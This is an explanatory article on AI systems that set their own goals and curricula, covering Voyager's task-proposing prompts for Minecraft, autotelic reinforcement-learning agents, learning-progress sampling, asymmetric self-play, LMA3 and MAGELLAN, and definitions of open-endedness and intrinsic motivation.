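# Goals that AI systems set for themselves: automatic curricula, self-proposed tasks and AI research ideas

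## What counts as a goal that an AI sets itself

Some AI systems write tasks, which they may attempt themselves or pass on. A task may be an errand in a game, a practice problem for another model or a question for a scientific study. One of the best-known examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes the full prompts for the agent.

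In one of those prompts, GPT-4 has to choose what the player should do next. The prompt first states an aim in the player's voice, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", then lists what the player is carrying, what is nearby and which tasks have already worked or failed. Suppose the player has just made a stone pickaxe. GPT-4 writes "Mine 5 iron_ore" (the wording comes from a sample task elsewhere in Voyager's prompts), and the agent goes off to dig. GPT-4 chose iron without being asked for it, but people had influenced that choice by writing a prompt that asks for diverse discoveries and recommends upgrading tools with better materials, which in Minecraft makes iron the obvious next step after stone.

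### Goals, tasks, rewards and policies

A language model is a program that continues a text. In a language-model agent, other software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model a written description of a situation, carries out whatever the model writes (such as code or a command to open a file), adds the result to the description and calls the model again.

Much of the vocabulary for goals is older than these agents and comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The score for a single step is the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the agent's next action based on its current situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Usually, engineers write the function that computes the reward, and the agent sees only the scores it earns.

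*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as a target position, an image or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. In Voyager, the description is the phrase "Mine 5 iron_ore", and a second GPT-4 prompt judges success from the task and the player's state afterwards. Wang and colleagues specify in this prompt that the final inventory is enough to judge a mining task. A player who already had five pieces of raw iron would presumably pass without mining any, so the system's actual goal is closer to "have five raw iron". A goal therefore depends as much on its success check, the test, program or judge that decides whether it has been met, as on its wording.

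Colas and colleagues use "task" only for a complete problem, made up of the surroundings, how they respond to actions, the starting point and the reward. Finding iron in a desert and finding it in a forest are then different tasks with the same goal. People who build language-model agents use the word more loosely, for the goal itself written as a sentence. In this looser sense, a proposed task is a specific goal that an AI system has written for itself or for someone else.

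An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. Colas and colleagues note that engineers can often turn an ordinary goal-pursuing agent into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside it. Whether a goal is self-set therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent. Voyager, for example, sends GPT-4 separate prompts for proposing tasks, writing the code that performs them and judging the outcome. The agent sets its own tasks if it includes this whole system, but if it is only the part that writes the code, every task comes from outside.

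### Subgoals and chosen tasks

An agent can also work out what a given goal requires and so come up with subgoals that nobody mentioned. For one comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choices with a ten-step list they had written by hand for getting a diamond. The seventh step is "Mine 3 iron ore", which is there because the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Anyone who knows the game's recipes would write much the same list. An agent that derived it unaided would deserve credit for planning, but the goal of getting a diamond would have determined nearly every step.

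"Discover as many diverse things as possible" settles far less. The player could cook mutton, fight a zombie or go fishing, and each would serve the directive. A goal is self-set in the more interesting sense when the system picked it from many that the directive would have allowed, and a rough test is to ask whether some quite different task would have done as well. Voyager's records give an idea of how much room there was. Wang and colleagues ran it three times under the same prompt. Only the first run produced a pufferfish, only the second a spyglass and only the third a clock. (Some of this will be down to the terrain.)

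All three runs, however, produced raw iron. So many things in Minecraft depend on iron tools that a player with almost any broad ambition will want some early on, so the opening example is a weaker case of free choice than it looks. The pufferfish is a better one. The same model, GPT-4, can also do plain subgoal planning in the same game. When Voyager was tested on fixed assignments such as crafting a compass, GPT-4 was told to break the assignment into steps.

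### Who decides what

"The AI chose its own goal" can refer to several decisions, each of which a person or an AI can make. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) separates three for automated science: setting the research area, formulating and selecting the specific question, and selecting which results to report. The table adds two more: setting the standing objective, which is the broad and lasting directive under which a system proposes tasks, and setting the success check. It shows who made each of the five decisions in Voyager and in Fujimura's system, a coding agent that picks a research question, does the study and writes the paper.

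| Decision | Voyager | Fujimura's research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing objective | People: make diverse discoveries, become the best player | A person: carry out a study and write it up |
| Area to look in | People: Minecraft, leaving out building, planting and trading | A person, in one or two sentences: societal problems that open data can address |
| Particular task | GPT-4 | The agent, from at least 15 candidates of its own per run |
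| Success check | GPT-4 as judge, following rules and sample verdicts from people | The agent's own planned tests, then a review by a model from another family |
| When to stop, what to report | People: a new task after four failed rounds of code, a cap on each run | A person: fixed time limits, and a commitment to report every run |

The middle row is the AI's clearest contribution in both columns. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "without human intervention" about Voyager, but it describes what happened after people had filled in most of the other rows.

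The last row is easy to overlook. Fujimura points out that the team behind The AI Scientist-v2, an earlier paper-writing system, chose the most promising of its outputs to submit to a workshop. Readers who see only the chosen paper will credit the AI with some judgement that people supplied. The area matters too, and if people don't set it, the agent still has to choose one. In the first of Fujimura's development runs, the instructions named no field and gave no procedure for choosing a question. The agent listed two candidates, chose a variant of the birthday problem from elementary probability and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours.

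Several of these decisions can also be shared. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) borrows a scale from research on how children learn. In direct instruction a tutor sets the child's goals step by step, in free play the child explores alone, and in guided play the tutor steps into the child's exploration to make it more fruitful. Sigaud and colleagues treat an agent as autonomous if it sets its own goals and learns from its own signals, which still leaves room for a teacher to influence the goals it picks. They think an agent that took no account of anyone else's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. Voyager's designers let GPT-4 choose the tasks but constrained it with a page of criteria, so guided play seems the right comparison, although the prompt casts GPT-4 as the mentor.

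### Open-endedness

A standing objective like Voyager's can never be completed, so judging a system's progress requires a measure of all its results over time. Diversity is a poor measure because a list of random numbers is also very diverse. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter criterion, calling a system open-ended to a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

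In their formal version, the observer watches a sequence of artifacts (designs, game strategies, proofs) and, having seen everything up to time t, predicts the artifact that will appear at a later time T. The error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T), and E is its expected value.

- The sequence is novel if for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at t, something harder to predict would always lie ahead.
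- It is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the history makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing pure static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the novelty returns, but learnability fails because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from its output, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing new in it. The definition lets the observer choose how to measure error, and that choice determines what counts as interesting.

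A system can also stop being open-ended. The agent AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world through an automatic curriculum, a procedure that chooses the next task based on what the learner can and cannot yet do. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, according to Hughes and colleagues.

A system can be open-ended without choosing its own goals. AlphaGo's goal throughout training was to win at Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that the experts could then learn from.

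### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Discussions of self-set goals lean heavily on the word "intrinsic", and it has two meanings that have little to do with each other.

The older meaning comes from psychology. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) calls a person intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for some separate outcome. A standard way to measure intrinsic motivation is to give people a task, tell them they are finished, and leave them alone with it and some other things to do. Researchers then measure how much time they spend going back to the task with no reward or approval on offer.

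Roboticists took up the idea to build machines that explore. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, found the psychologists' accounts too loose to program and set out a typology of computational versions. In a follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they also clear up a confusion between "intrinsic" and "internal", using the example of a child doing homework. If the child works to avoid punishment by the parents, the motivation is extrinsic and its source is external. If the child works in the hope of a dream job years later, the source is internal, but the motivation is still extrinsic because the homework is only a means. A child who does maths problems for fun is intrinsically motivated. Where a reward comes from is therefore a separate question from what it is for. Another of their examples, a child who loves tennis and puts up with cycling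 to the court, again illustrates the difference between a goal and a subgoal.

What makes an activity interesting in itself, for a machine? Oudeyer and Kaplan answer that the interest must come from comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever those pieces mean. A robot that seeks out surprises qualifies, and one that seeks out a charging point does not. They sort the possible mechanisms into three families:

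- Knowledge-based mechanisms compare what the robot predicted with what it then sensed, and so can reward surprise or improving predictions.
- Competence-based mechanisms compare a goal that the robot generated with how far it got. Autotelic agents belong to this family, and it is the only one of the three built around goals.
- Morphological mechanisms look at relations among the robot's sensor readings at a given moment, without drawing on anything it has learned.

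The second meaning of "intrinsic" is common in discussions of language models. In this sense, an intrinsic goal is one that a model tends to pursue across different prompts without being told to. The opposite is an instructed goal, which the model pursues because it was told to in a prompt, by a user or by another agent. A model may pursue an intrinsic goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. For example, a model that tried to collect money under every prompt would have an intrinsic goal, even if it collected the money only to spend it.

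One small experiment shows that each of the two can occur without the other. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tools for reading and writing files and had it set itself a task at the start of each run. When the system prompt encouraged it to be curious and explore, the agent looked through its files, though it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Without that encouragement, it did not explore at all. Exploring with no further purpose is roughly what psychologists mean by curiosity, but here it depended on the prompt. A strict reader of Ryan and Deci might object that an agent told to be curious is merely obedient. The objection has less force against Oudeyer and Kaplan's account, which depends on the kind of reward, whatever its origin.

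Without a user's request, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime number checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. A preference for novelty is unlikely to explain the repeated square-number programs. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the agent's choices to how common such exercises are in the model's training data. That makes the choices a candidate for an intrinsic goal in the second sense, but a weak one, because this was an informal study of a single small model, and the same researchers found that its choice of tasks was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

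A task that an AI wrote may still be one it was told to pursue. In Voyager, people instructed GPT-4 to name a task, described the sort of task they wanted and built software that passes its answer to another GPT-4 prompt as an assignment. They did not choose the specific tasks, such as those involving iron or a pufferfish. Nachkov and colleagues hold that an agent's goals are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt", even when the prompt is as vague as an order to maximise creative impact. But a constraint that loose would permit thousands of different tasks, so it doesn't fully explain why the model wrote down a particular one. Calling that task instructed attributes it to the people and their prompt, while calling it intrinsic attributes it to a leaning of the model's own, which should persist when somebody changes the prompt.

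## Learning agents that choose goals for what they can learn

GPT-4 could suggest sensible tasks to Voyager because it had already learned a great deal about Minecraft. Earlier self-directed agents started with no such knowledge, so their designers needed another way to decide what an agent should practise next. One method that has held up well is to have the agent practise whatever it is currently getting better at.

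Most of these systems are autotelic agents trained by reinforcement learning. A survey by Colas and colleagues describes the training loop these agents share. The loop is easiest to follow with an example, such as a simulated robot arm at a table with a cube on it.

### The training loop

1. The agent needs a way to write goals down. Here a goal's description, z_g, is a target position for the cube. Its reward function, R_g, returns 1 if the cube is within a small distance of the target and 0 otherwise.
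2. The agent observes the starting situation, and a goal sampler picks a target.
3. The agent acts. Its policy takes the goal as an input alongside the current state, so a single neural network can pursue any target and carry over what it learns from one to the next.
4. The agent stores what happened in a memory.
5. To train, it draws a batch of old experience from the memory, swaps some of the goals for others and scores each step with the reward function.
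6. It updates the policy from those scores. It also updates the goal sampler and, in the more ambitious systems, the goal descriptions and the reward function.

The swap in step 5 is called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the target was the far left corner and the arm knocked the cube to the right edge. Every step of that attempt scores 0. Nearly all early attempts fail like this, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. But the same movements would have succeeded if the target had been that spot on the right edge. The agent therefore copies the attempt with that spot as the target, and the reward function returns a 1.

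Relabelling works only because the agent, unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, has access to the reward function and can apply it to any goal. It also can't teach an agent anything the agent has never done by accident, so an arm that has never lifted the cube gets no examples of lifting.

Some agents try to match a target image rather than reach a position, and others try to satisfy a sentence such as "grow any blue object", which is either true of the world or not. Agent57, which plays Atari games, chooses at the start of each episode how to weigh the game's rewards against rewards for exploring. Colas and colleagues count even that weighting as a goal, although Agent57's developers never described it as one.

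### Practising what is improving

The loop does not specify how the sampler should choose goals. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule based on learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a goal. The arm faces two cubes and has four kinds of goal: reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a spot on the table, carry it to a point in space, or stack it on the other cube. The agent chooses a kind of goal, then picks a random target of that kind.

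To choose the kind, the agent spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself. Its competence at each kind is its success rate over the last l tests, and the learning progress, LP, is that rate minus the rate over the l tests before. With N kinds of goal, the probability of choosing kind i is

p(i) = ε × 1/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|

The first term chooses goals at random, and ε sets the share of practice assigned this way. The second term divides the rest among the goals in proportion to progress. Here is how the rule would split practice among three goals, first with ε at 0 and then at 0.2.

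| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Absolute change | Share of practice, ε = 0 | Share of practice, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 86% | 75% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 14% | 18% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 7% |

The changes total 0.35, and A's share is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. B gets little practice because the agent has nearly mastered it.

C gets none, which is right if C is impossible but wrong if it is only too hard for now, and the success rates don't show which is the case. In one CURIOUS run, carrying and stacking showed hardly any progress for the first 35,000 episodes, and the arm later learned both. An agent that had permanently dropped them at episode 10,000 would never have found out that it could learn them. The random term is there mainly to prevent this. It also gets the agent started, because every LP is zero at first and the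 second term has no progress to divide among the goals.

Using the absolute value of LP lets the rule detect forgetting. If success on B fell from 0.95 to 0.65, its LP would be −0.30 and the rule would send the agent back to practise it. At around episode 80,000 of the same run, the arm got worse at carrying the cube for no obvious reason, and the rule shifted practice back to that task. Colas and colleagues then caused a drop in performance deliberately by shifting the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. Agents using learning progress needed 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of their earlier performance, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000.

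The experiments also included up to seven impossible kinds of goal, which all required pushing cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. With seven impossible kinds and four achievable ones, an agent that chooses among them at random wastes about 64% of its attempts. The advantage of CURIOUS grew with the number of impossible kinds.

The wandering cubes also show the problem with rewarding novelty alone. They keep forming arrangements the agent hasn't seen before, so an agent rewarded only for novelty could watch them forever and learn nothing. Its success rate at pushing them would stay at zero, which is why an agent that chooses goals by learning progress almost never practices pushing them.

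Another popular rule is to pick goals of intermediate difficulty, but Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that chance can also mislead agents that follow this rule. If a goal depends on a coin toss, the agent succeeds half the time, which looks like the ideal level of difficulty, but practice can't improve its success rate.

Learning progress works better with the coin toss, though not perfectly. A success rate measured over 50 tosses typically changes by about 0.08 from one batch of 50 to the next. Because the rule uses absolute values, it would count that chance variation as progress, and the agent would practise the coin toss more than goal B. Longer records reduce the variation but make the agent slower to detect real change. In CURIOUS, running averages kept the agent practising some skills after it had mastered them. A later system, DECSTR, multiplies learning progress by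 the failure rate, which would cut B's share to under 2% in the example above.

### Asymmetric self-play

Estimating progress takes repeated attempts at each goal. An alternative is to train a second agent to find goals at the right level. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) called the two agents Alice and Bob in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Alice proposes a task by acting in the world for a while and then stopping. Bob then has to reach the state Alice reached, starting where she started, if the world can be reset, or undo what she did if the world is reversible.

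If t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a scaling constant, their rewards are

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

When Bob fails, t_B is set to the time left in the episode after Alice's turn. Suppose an episode has 80 steps, ignoring γ. If Alice uses 10 steps and Bob fails, Bob's time is 70 and Alice earns 60. If she uses 30 steps and he fails, his time is 50 and she earns 20. If Bob repeats a 10-step task in 10 steps, Alice earns nothing. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob still can't do, which tends to lie just beyond his current ability. Once Bob learns it, the reward disappears and Alice has to find something harder.

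Sukhbaatar and colleagues also prove that, in worlds with finitely many states and no randomness, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states if neither agent can improve without the other changing. Otherwise, Alice could earn a reward by proposing a journey on which Bob is slow and taking the fast route herself.

In a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice's tasks at first involved no objects, then one, then two and then three. When the researchers replaced Alice with an agent that moved at random, its tasks never involved more than one object. In the opening of the strategy game StarCraft, where the real task was to build soldiers, agents that had also practised through self-play learned much faster and ended up building more. These comparisons count only episodes of the real task, not self-play, so they show that the agents needed less rewarded practice,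 but not necessarily less computing time. In the maze, where the real task always began in the dark, self-play helped much less when it had mostly taught Bob to leave the light off.

A team at OpenAI later scaled the method up to a simulated robot arm. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), Alice rearranges objects on a table and Bob has to reproduce the arrangement. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds, with no penalty for taking a long time. Alice has to produce each arrangement with an identical arm, so every goal has at least one solution. When Bob fails, Bob also trains by imitating Alice's movements. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test task.

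Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on tasks they had designed by hand and left out of the training. With one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack them. They also trained agents directly on the test tasks with carefully designed curricula, but none of those agents learned to lift or stack. A larger version, trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes, could set a table and solve simple puzzles, but had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks. Alice also came up with goals that weren't among the tests, such as a tower held steady with one of the arm's joints. All of this happened in simulation, because Bob has to start from exactly the same state as Alice. When language models write their own training problems, it is also difficult to reward them for proposing tasks that are hard but possible.

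### New terrains and new sentences

Alice can only rearrange what is already on the table, while POET, a system from 2019, also generates new environments. Plappert and colleagues describe this line of work as an automated way to keep discovering challenging two-dimensional terrains, along with policies that can walk across them. POET keeps a new terrain only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current policies, and it also tests policies from one terrain on the others.

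PAIRED, from 2020, uses three learners. One builds an environment, such as a maze, and the other two try to solve it. The builder's reward is the amount by which one solver, its ally, outscores the other. The builder therefore gets no reward for an impossible maze, which both solvers fail, or for a trivial one, which both solve.

In Colas and colleagues' strict terminology, POET and PAIRED generate new tasks but not new goals, because POET's walker always has to cross the terrain and PAIRED's maze solver always has to reach the exit.

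*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for writing goals as sentences. First, a sentence can leave out what the agent can't control. If the goal is an image of a garden, the agent may try to match the colour of the sky, whereas "go to the garden" doesn't mention the sky. Second, the agent can recombine parts of sentences to invent goals that go beyond anything it has done.

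The IMAGINE agent (2020) uses the second property. A simulated partner describes what the agent has done, and the agent learns from these descriptions to recognise when it has met a goal. It then imagines new goals by finding templates in the sentences and swapping words between them. In a kitchen example from *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), an agent that knows "cut the apple", "pick the apple" and "cut the parsley" can come up with picking up the parsley. The same method can produce goals that make no sense, such as "open the parsley". According to the survey, practising imagined goals helped IMAGINE explore and handle instructions it hadn't met before.

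### LMA3: a language model inside the loop

LMA3, the agent in that 2023 paper, replaces IMAGINE's templates and simulated partner with a language model, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Its makers treat the model as a crude stand-in for the human culture from which people pick up many of their goals. The test environment was CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven ingredients and four tools, where each episode lasts 25 actions. The language model takes over three parts of the training loop:

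- As the relabeller, it reads the record of an attempt and lists up to ten things the agent achieved and when.
- As the goal generator, it reads the previous attempt and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It proposes a more ambitious goal and breaks it into two to four of the known ones.
- As the reward function, it reads the record again and judges which goals the agent met, including the ones on the relabeller's list.

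The learning was simple. The kitchen was identical every time, and the agent stored the shortest sequence of actions that had worked for each goal.

In 10,000 episodes LMA3 collected around 9,000 differently worded goals, including "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "waste food". The number of separate skills is smaller, since "grab" and "pick up" count as different. To check whether the agent had learned things that people care about, the researchers wrote 69 test goals, such as slicing a particular ingredient or opening the fridge. The agent reached a large share of them. Its score rose to 98% only after a program that recognised all 69 goals exactly searched the agent's memory for action sequences that achieved them, because LMA3 had done nearly everything on the list but had not always labelled it that way.

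The goal generator made little difference. Agents without it also scored 98%, and it raised the variety of goals only slightly. Almost everything it proposed was some kind of recipe. Variety rose more, and for longer, when Colas and colleagues replaced eleven plain examples in the relabeller's prompt with eleven more abstract ones, such as "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". The variety in LMA3's goals therefore came more from how the model described past attempts, and from a few lines written by people, than from the new goals it proposed.

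The reward function also made mistakes. It missed 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of failures when checked against human judgements of 100 attempts. A false success can do lasting damage because the memory keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, and a short sequence that doesn't work can replace a longer one that does.

Relabelling an attempt with every goal it achieved can cause problems too. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained agents in ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics. Goals were phrases from the game's descriptions of the room, and the hardest involved boiling and freezing water. One valid goal was "the agent", which was always achieved because the agent is always there. After each attempt, an outside program called the "social peer" reported which goals the agent had met. This feedback had to be selective, because a full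 list filled the agent's memory with trivial details and kept it from making more interesting discoveries. The agents also needed to replay their rare successes at hard goals more often than chance, and they did better when they practised sequences of goals they were moderately good at.

### Predicting progress from a goal's wording

LMA3 didn't track its own learning progress, which is hard to do with thousands of written goals. An agent with 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes can try each goal only 20 times on average, which is too few to measure a change in the success rate on that goal. Grouping similar goals helps, but someone has to define the groups.

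Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, had a language model predict the success rates instead. Their agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters, which learns by reinforcement in a text game called Little-Zoo. The game is about picking things up and growing plants and animals. A second copy of the model reads a goal, together with the starting scene, and estimates the agent's chance of success. It trains on the results of recent attempts, and the system keeps older versions of it. The learning progress on a goal is the absolute difference between the current version's estimate and an older version's:

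|LP(g)| ≈ |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The copy learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so a success at one goal also raises its estimate for others like it, including some the agent has never tried.

Little-Zoo is a hard test for a goal sampler. Four in five goals are impossible, often because the scene lacks something the agent needs. For example, growing a lion depends on having plants, which need water. Only about 25 of the 25,000 goals involve growing a carnivore. The agent chose all its goals at random at first, and the random share then fell to 20%. Among methods without human-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. A method that had such groups learned faster, partly because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could easily skip.

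MAGELLAN's estimates were reasonably accurate for goals outside the training set. Their average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately, though the error for carnivores was 0.30. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising from a small model in a controlled game to open-ended learning in the real world. Their agent also chose from goals that the researchers supplied rather than inventing its own. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that larger language models may choose goals quite differently from human learners.

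### What the designer still fixes

The survey by Colas and colleagues classifies 27 autotelic systems by how much the agents learn for themselves. In 12 of them, engineers supplied both the form of the goals and the reward function, which is the rule for deciding whether the agent has reached a goal. In another 9, the agent learned its own way of representing goals, but engineers still supplied the reward function. Only 6 systems learned both, and most of these worked within a narrow range of goals, such as camera images or positions in a maze.

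The goal space limits which goals an agent can choose. CURIOUS could not choose to spin a cube or throw it off the table, because neither is one of its four kinds of goal. Alice had more freedom at OpenAI's simulated table, but an episode ended if an object fell off, and Alice lost 3 points for leaving one outside a marked area. Plappert and colleagues write that their method finds goals "without any human priors", which is true of the particular arrangements, but these rules are human priors. LMA3 had the broadest goal space, anything that ChatGPT could put into words, though the kitchen limited what the agent could do.

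Designers also choose what makes a goal attractive to an agent, such as learning progress, novelty or another agent's failure. That choice can explain more of the agent's behaviour than any single goal does. For example, CURIOUS practises stacking while its success rate at stacking is changing and largely drops it once the rate levels off. The survey suggests that an agent like this in effect has a goal about its own learning, which its designers gave it.

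According to Sigaud and colleagues, a teacher can influence both the goal space and the sampling rule. To get the arm to tidy the table, the teacher could change which goals the agent can represent, or make it more likely to sample tidy arrangements, and still let it choose each target.

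## Voyager and the use of language models to set tasks

CURIOUS needed many attempts at a goal to determine whether to keep practising it, whereas Voyager's software prompts GPT-4 for the next task. GPT-4 does not change while the agent plays. The agent stores what it learns in a list of completed tasks, a list of failed tasks and a library of programs that worked.

### What GPT-4 reads before it names a task

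In the part of the prompt that stays the same throughout, Wang and colleagues state the player's "ultimate goal" of diverse discoveries and then list eight criteria for a good task. GPT-4 should answer with a single short phrase that specifies items and amounts, in a form such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". The task should be "novel and interesting" but not too hard, and it should repeat an earlier one only if the player needs more resources. GPT-4 must not suggest building a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore rather than stay in one place.

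The last criterion exists because of how Voyager checks success. The version of GPT-4 it used could read only text, so it could not see whether a wall was standing. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote the prompt to exclude any task that someone would have to verify by looking at the screen, including building, planting and trading, which make up much of what people do in Minecraft.

Each time, the software fills in the rest of the prompt with the player's current state and the completed and failed tasks. At first, the state includes only the player's position and equipment, nearby blocks and a few core items such as logs, coal and pickaxes. The software adds nearby creatures to the prompt after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, the terrain type after ten, and health, hunger and time after fifteen. Wang and colleagues chose this schedule so that the agent would begin with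 basic skills.

After fifteen tasks, the prompt also includes background information. To produce this, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes five to ten questions about the player's situation, such as which ores a sparse jungle contains, and then answers them. It can consult a Minecraft wiki, although Wang and colleagues found that it had enough knowledge of the game to answer without one.

GPT-4 replies with a few words of reasoning and one task. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1 for proposing tasks, to vary the tasks slightly, and to 0 for everything else.

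### One task through the loop

One of the paper's examples is crafting a stone shovel, which takes one piece of cobblestone and two sticks. The paper shows a failed attempt and its correction. The other steps below come from Voyager's general procedure.

1. GPT-4 names the task, and the software copies the phrase into a second prompt, for writing code. GPT-3.5 adds a general suggestion about how to do it.
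2. The software searches the library for the five stored programs most relevant to that suggestion. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. GPT-4 reads those programs, the player's state and a set of ready-made functions for actions such as mining and crafting. It then writes a program in JavaScript, under instructions to make it general enough to reuse.
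4. The software runs the program in the game. The log shows that the player can't make the shovel without two more sticks, and can't make the sticks without two more planks.
5. The GPT-4 prompt that judges success, which Wang and colleagues call the critic, returns a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, advice on what to fix.
6. GPT-4 reads the log, any error messages and the advice, and adds lines to the program that obtain planks and turn them into sticks. The software runs the new version, and the critic judges again.
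7. Once the verdict is true, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and the software stores the program under the embedding of that description. The task joins the completed list, and GPT-4 proposes another.

If the critic has not approved the result after four rounds of code, the software moves the task to the failed list and asks GPT-4 for a different one. GPT-4 can propose the failed task again later, perhaps when the player has better tools.

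The critic relies on indirect evidence. In the sample verdicts that Wang and colleagues wrote for it, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the player has killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that the player has eaten. Flesh from an earlier fight would presumably pass too, as with iron that the player already had. The critic also makes the opposite mistake. For example, it has failed to accept spider string as a sign that the player beat a spider.

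GPT-4 occasionally set impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in Minecraft. A copper sword was a reasonable guess, since the game had copper ingots and swords made of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond. Voyager has no measure of learning progress to steer it away from such goals. It gives up on a task after four rounds and adds it to a list of failed tasks, which keeps it from trying forever but doesn't prevent GPT-4 from proposing other impossible items.

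### How well Voyager did

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for running a language model as an agent, which they adapted to Minecraft. Each system had three runs of 160 rounds of prompting. The item lists in the paper give these totals:

| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 58 | 67 |
| AutoGPT | 11 | 22 | 25 |
| Reflexion | 5 | 5 | 5 |
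| ReAct | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Voyager found 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the best of the other systems. Three runs is a small sample, but Voyager's worst run found more than twice as many items as any other system's best run. The other systems were built for text problems, had no skill library, and received their whole objective in one sentence about exploring and getting as many items as possible. The comparison therefore tests Voyager as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of task-setting.

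The evidence on diamond tools is weaker. Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, after 102 rounds, and no other system made any.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of Voyager one at a time. When they replaced GPT-4's choices of task with random ones, the agent found 93% fewer items. The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, so each was possible in principle, but the agent might be told to get a diamond sword before it had a wooden pickaxe. The result shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4 is good at choosing them, because a list sorted by difficulty might have done just as well. The hand-written ten-step list also did worse than GPT-4, but it led only to a diamond, while the score counted how many different items the agent found.

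Voyager found 73% fewer items without its critic, probably in part because it had time for fewer tasks. Without a check on whether a task was complete, it spent four rounds on each one, even if the first had succeeded, which limited it to 40 tasks in 160 rounds.

The programs that Voyager stored also helped with tasks it hadn't chosen. In a new world with an empty inventory, it completed each of the four tasks that people gave it in all three attempts. It took 19 rounds on average to make a diamond pickaxe. Without the stored programs it took 36, and one of the three attempts failed. AutoGPT failed at all four tasks on its own, but completed three of them at least once when it could use Voyager's programs.

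### The assumption that models know what is interesting

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "interesting" tasks and gave it a few hints, such as looking for rare resources, but mostly relied on its interpretation of the word. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) made this reliance on a model's sense of what is interesting an explicit principle. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on enough of their writing should have learned those judgements.

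They wanted such a model because measuring learning progress doesn't separate worthwhile tasks from pointless ones that happen to be learnable. An agent could keep improving forever at arranging silverware in slightly different patterns. Formulas for novelty have a similar weakness, since an agent can score well on them with results that differ only on the surface.

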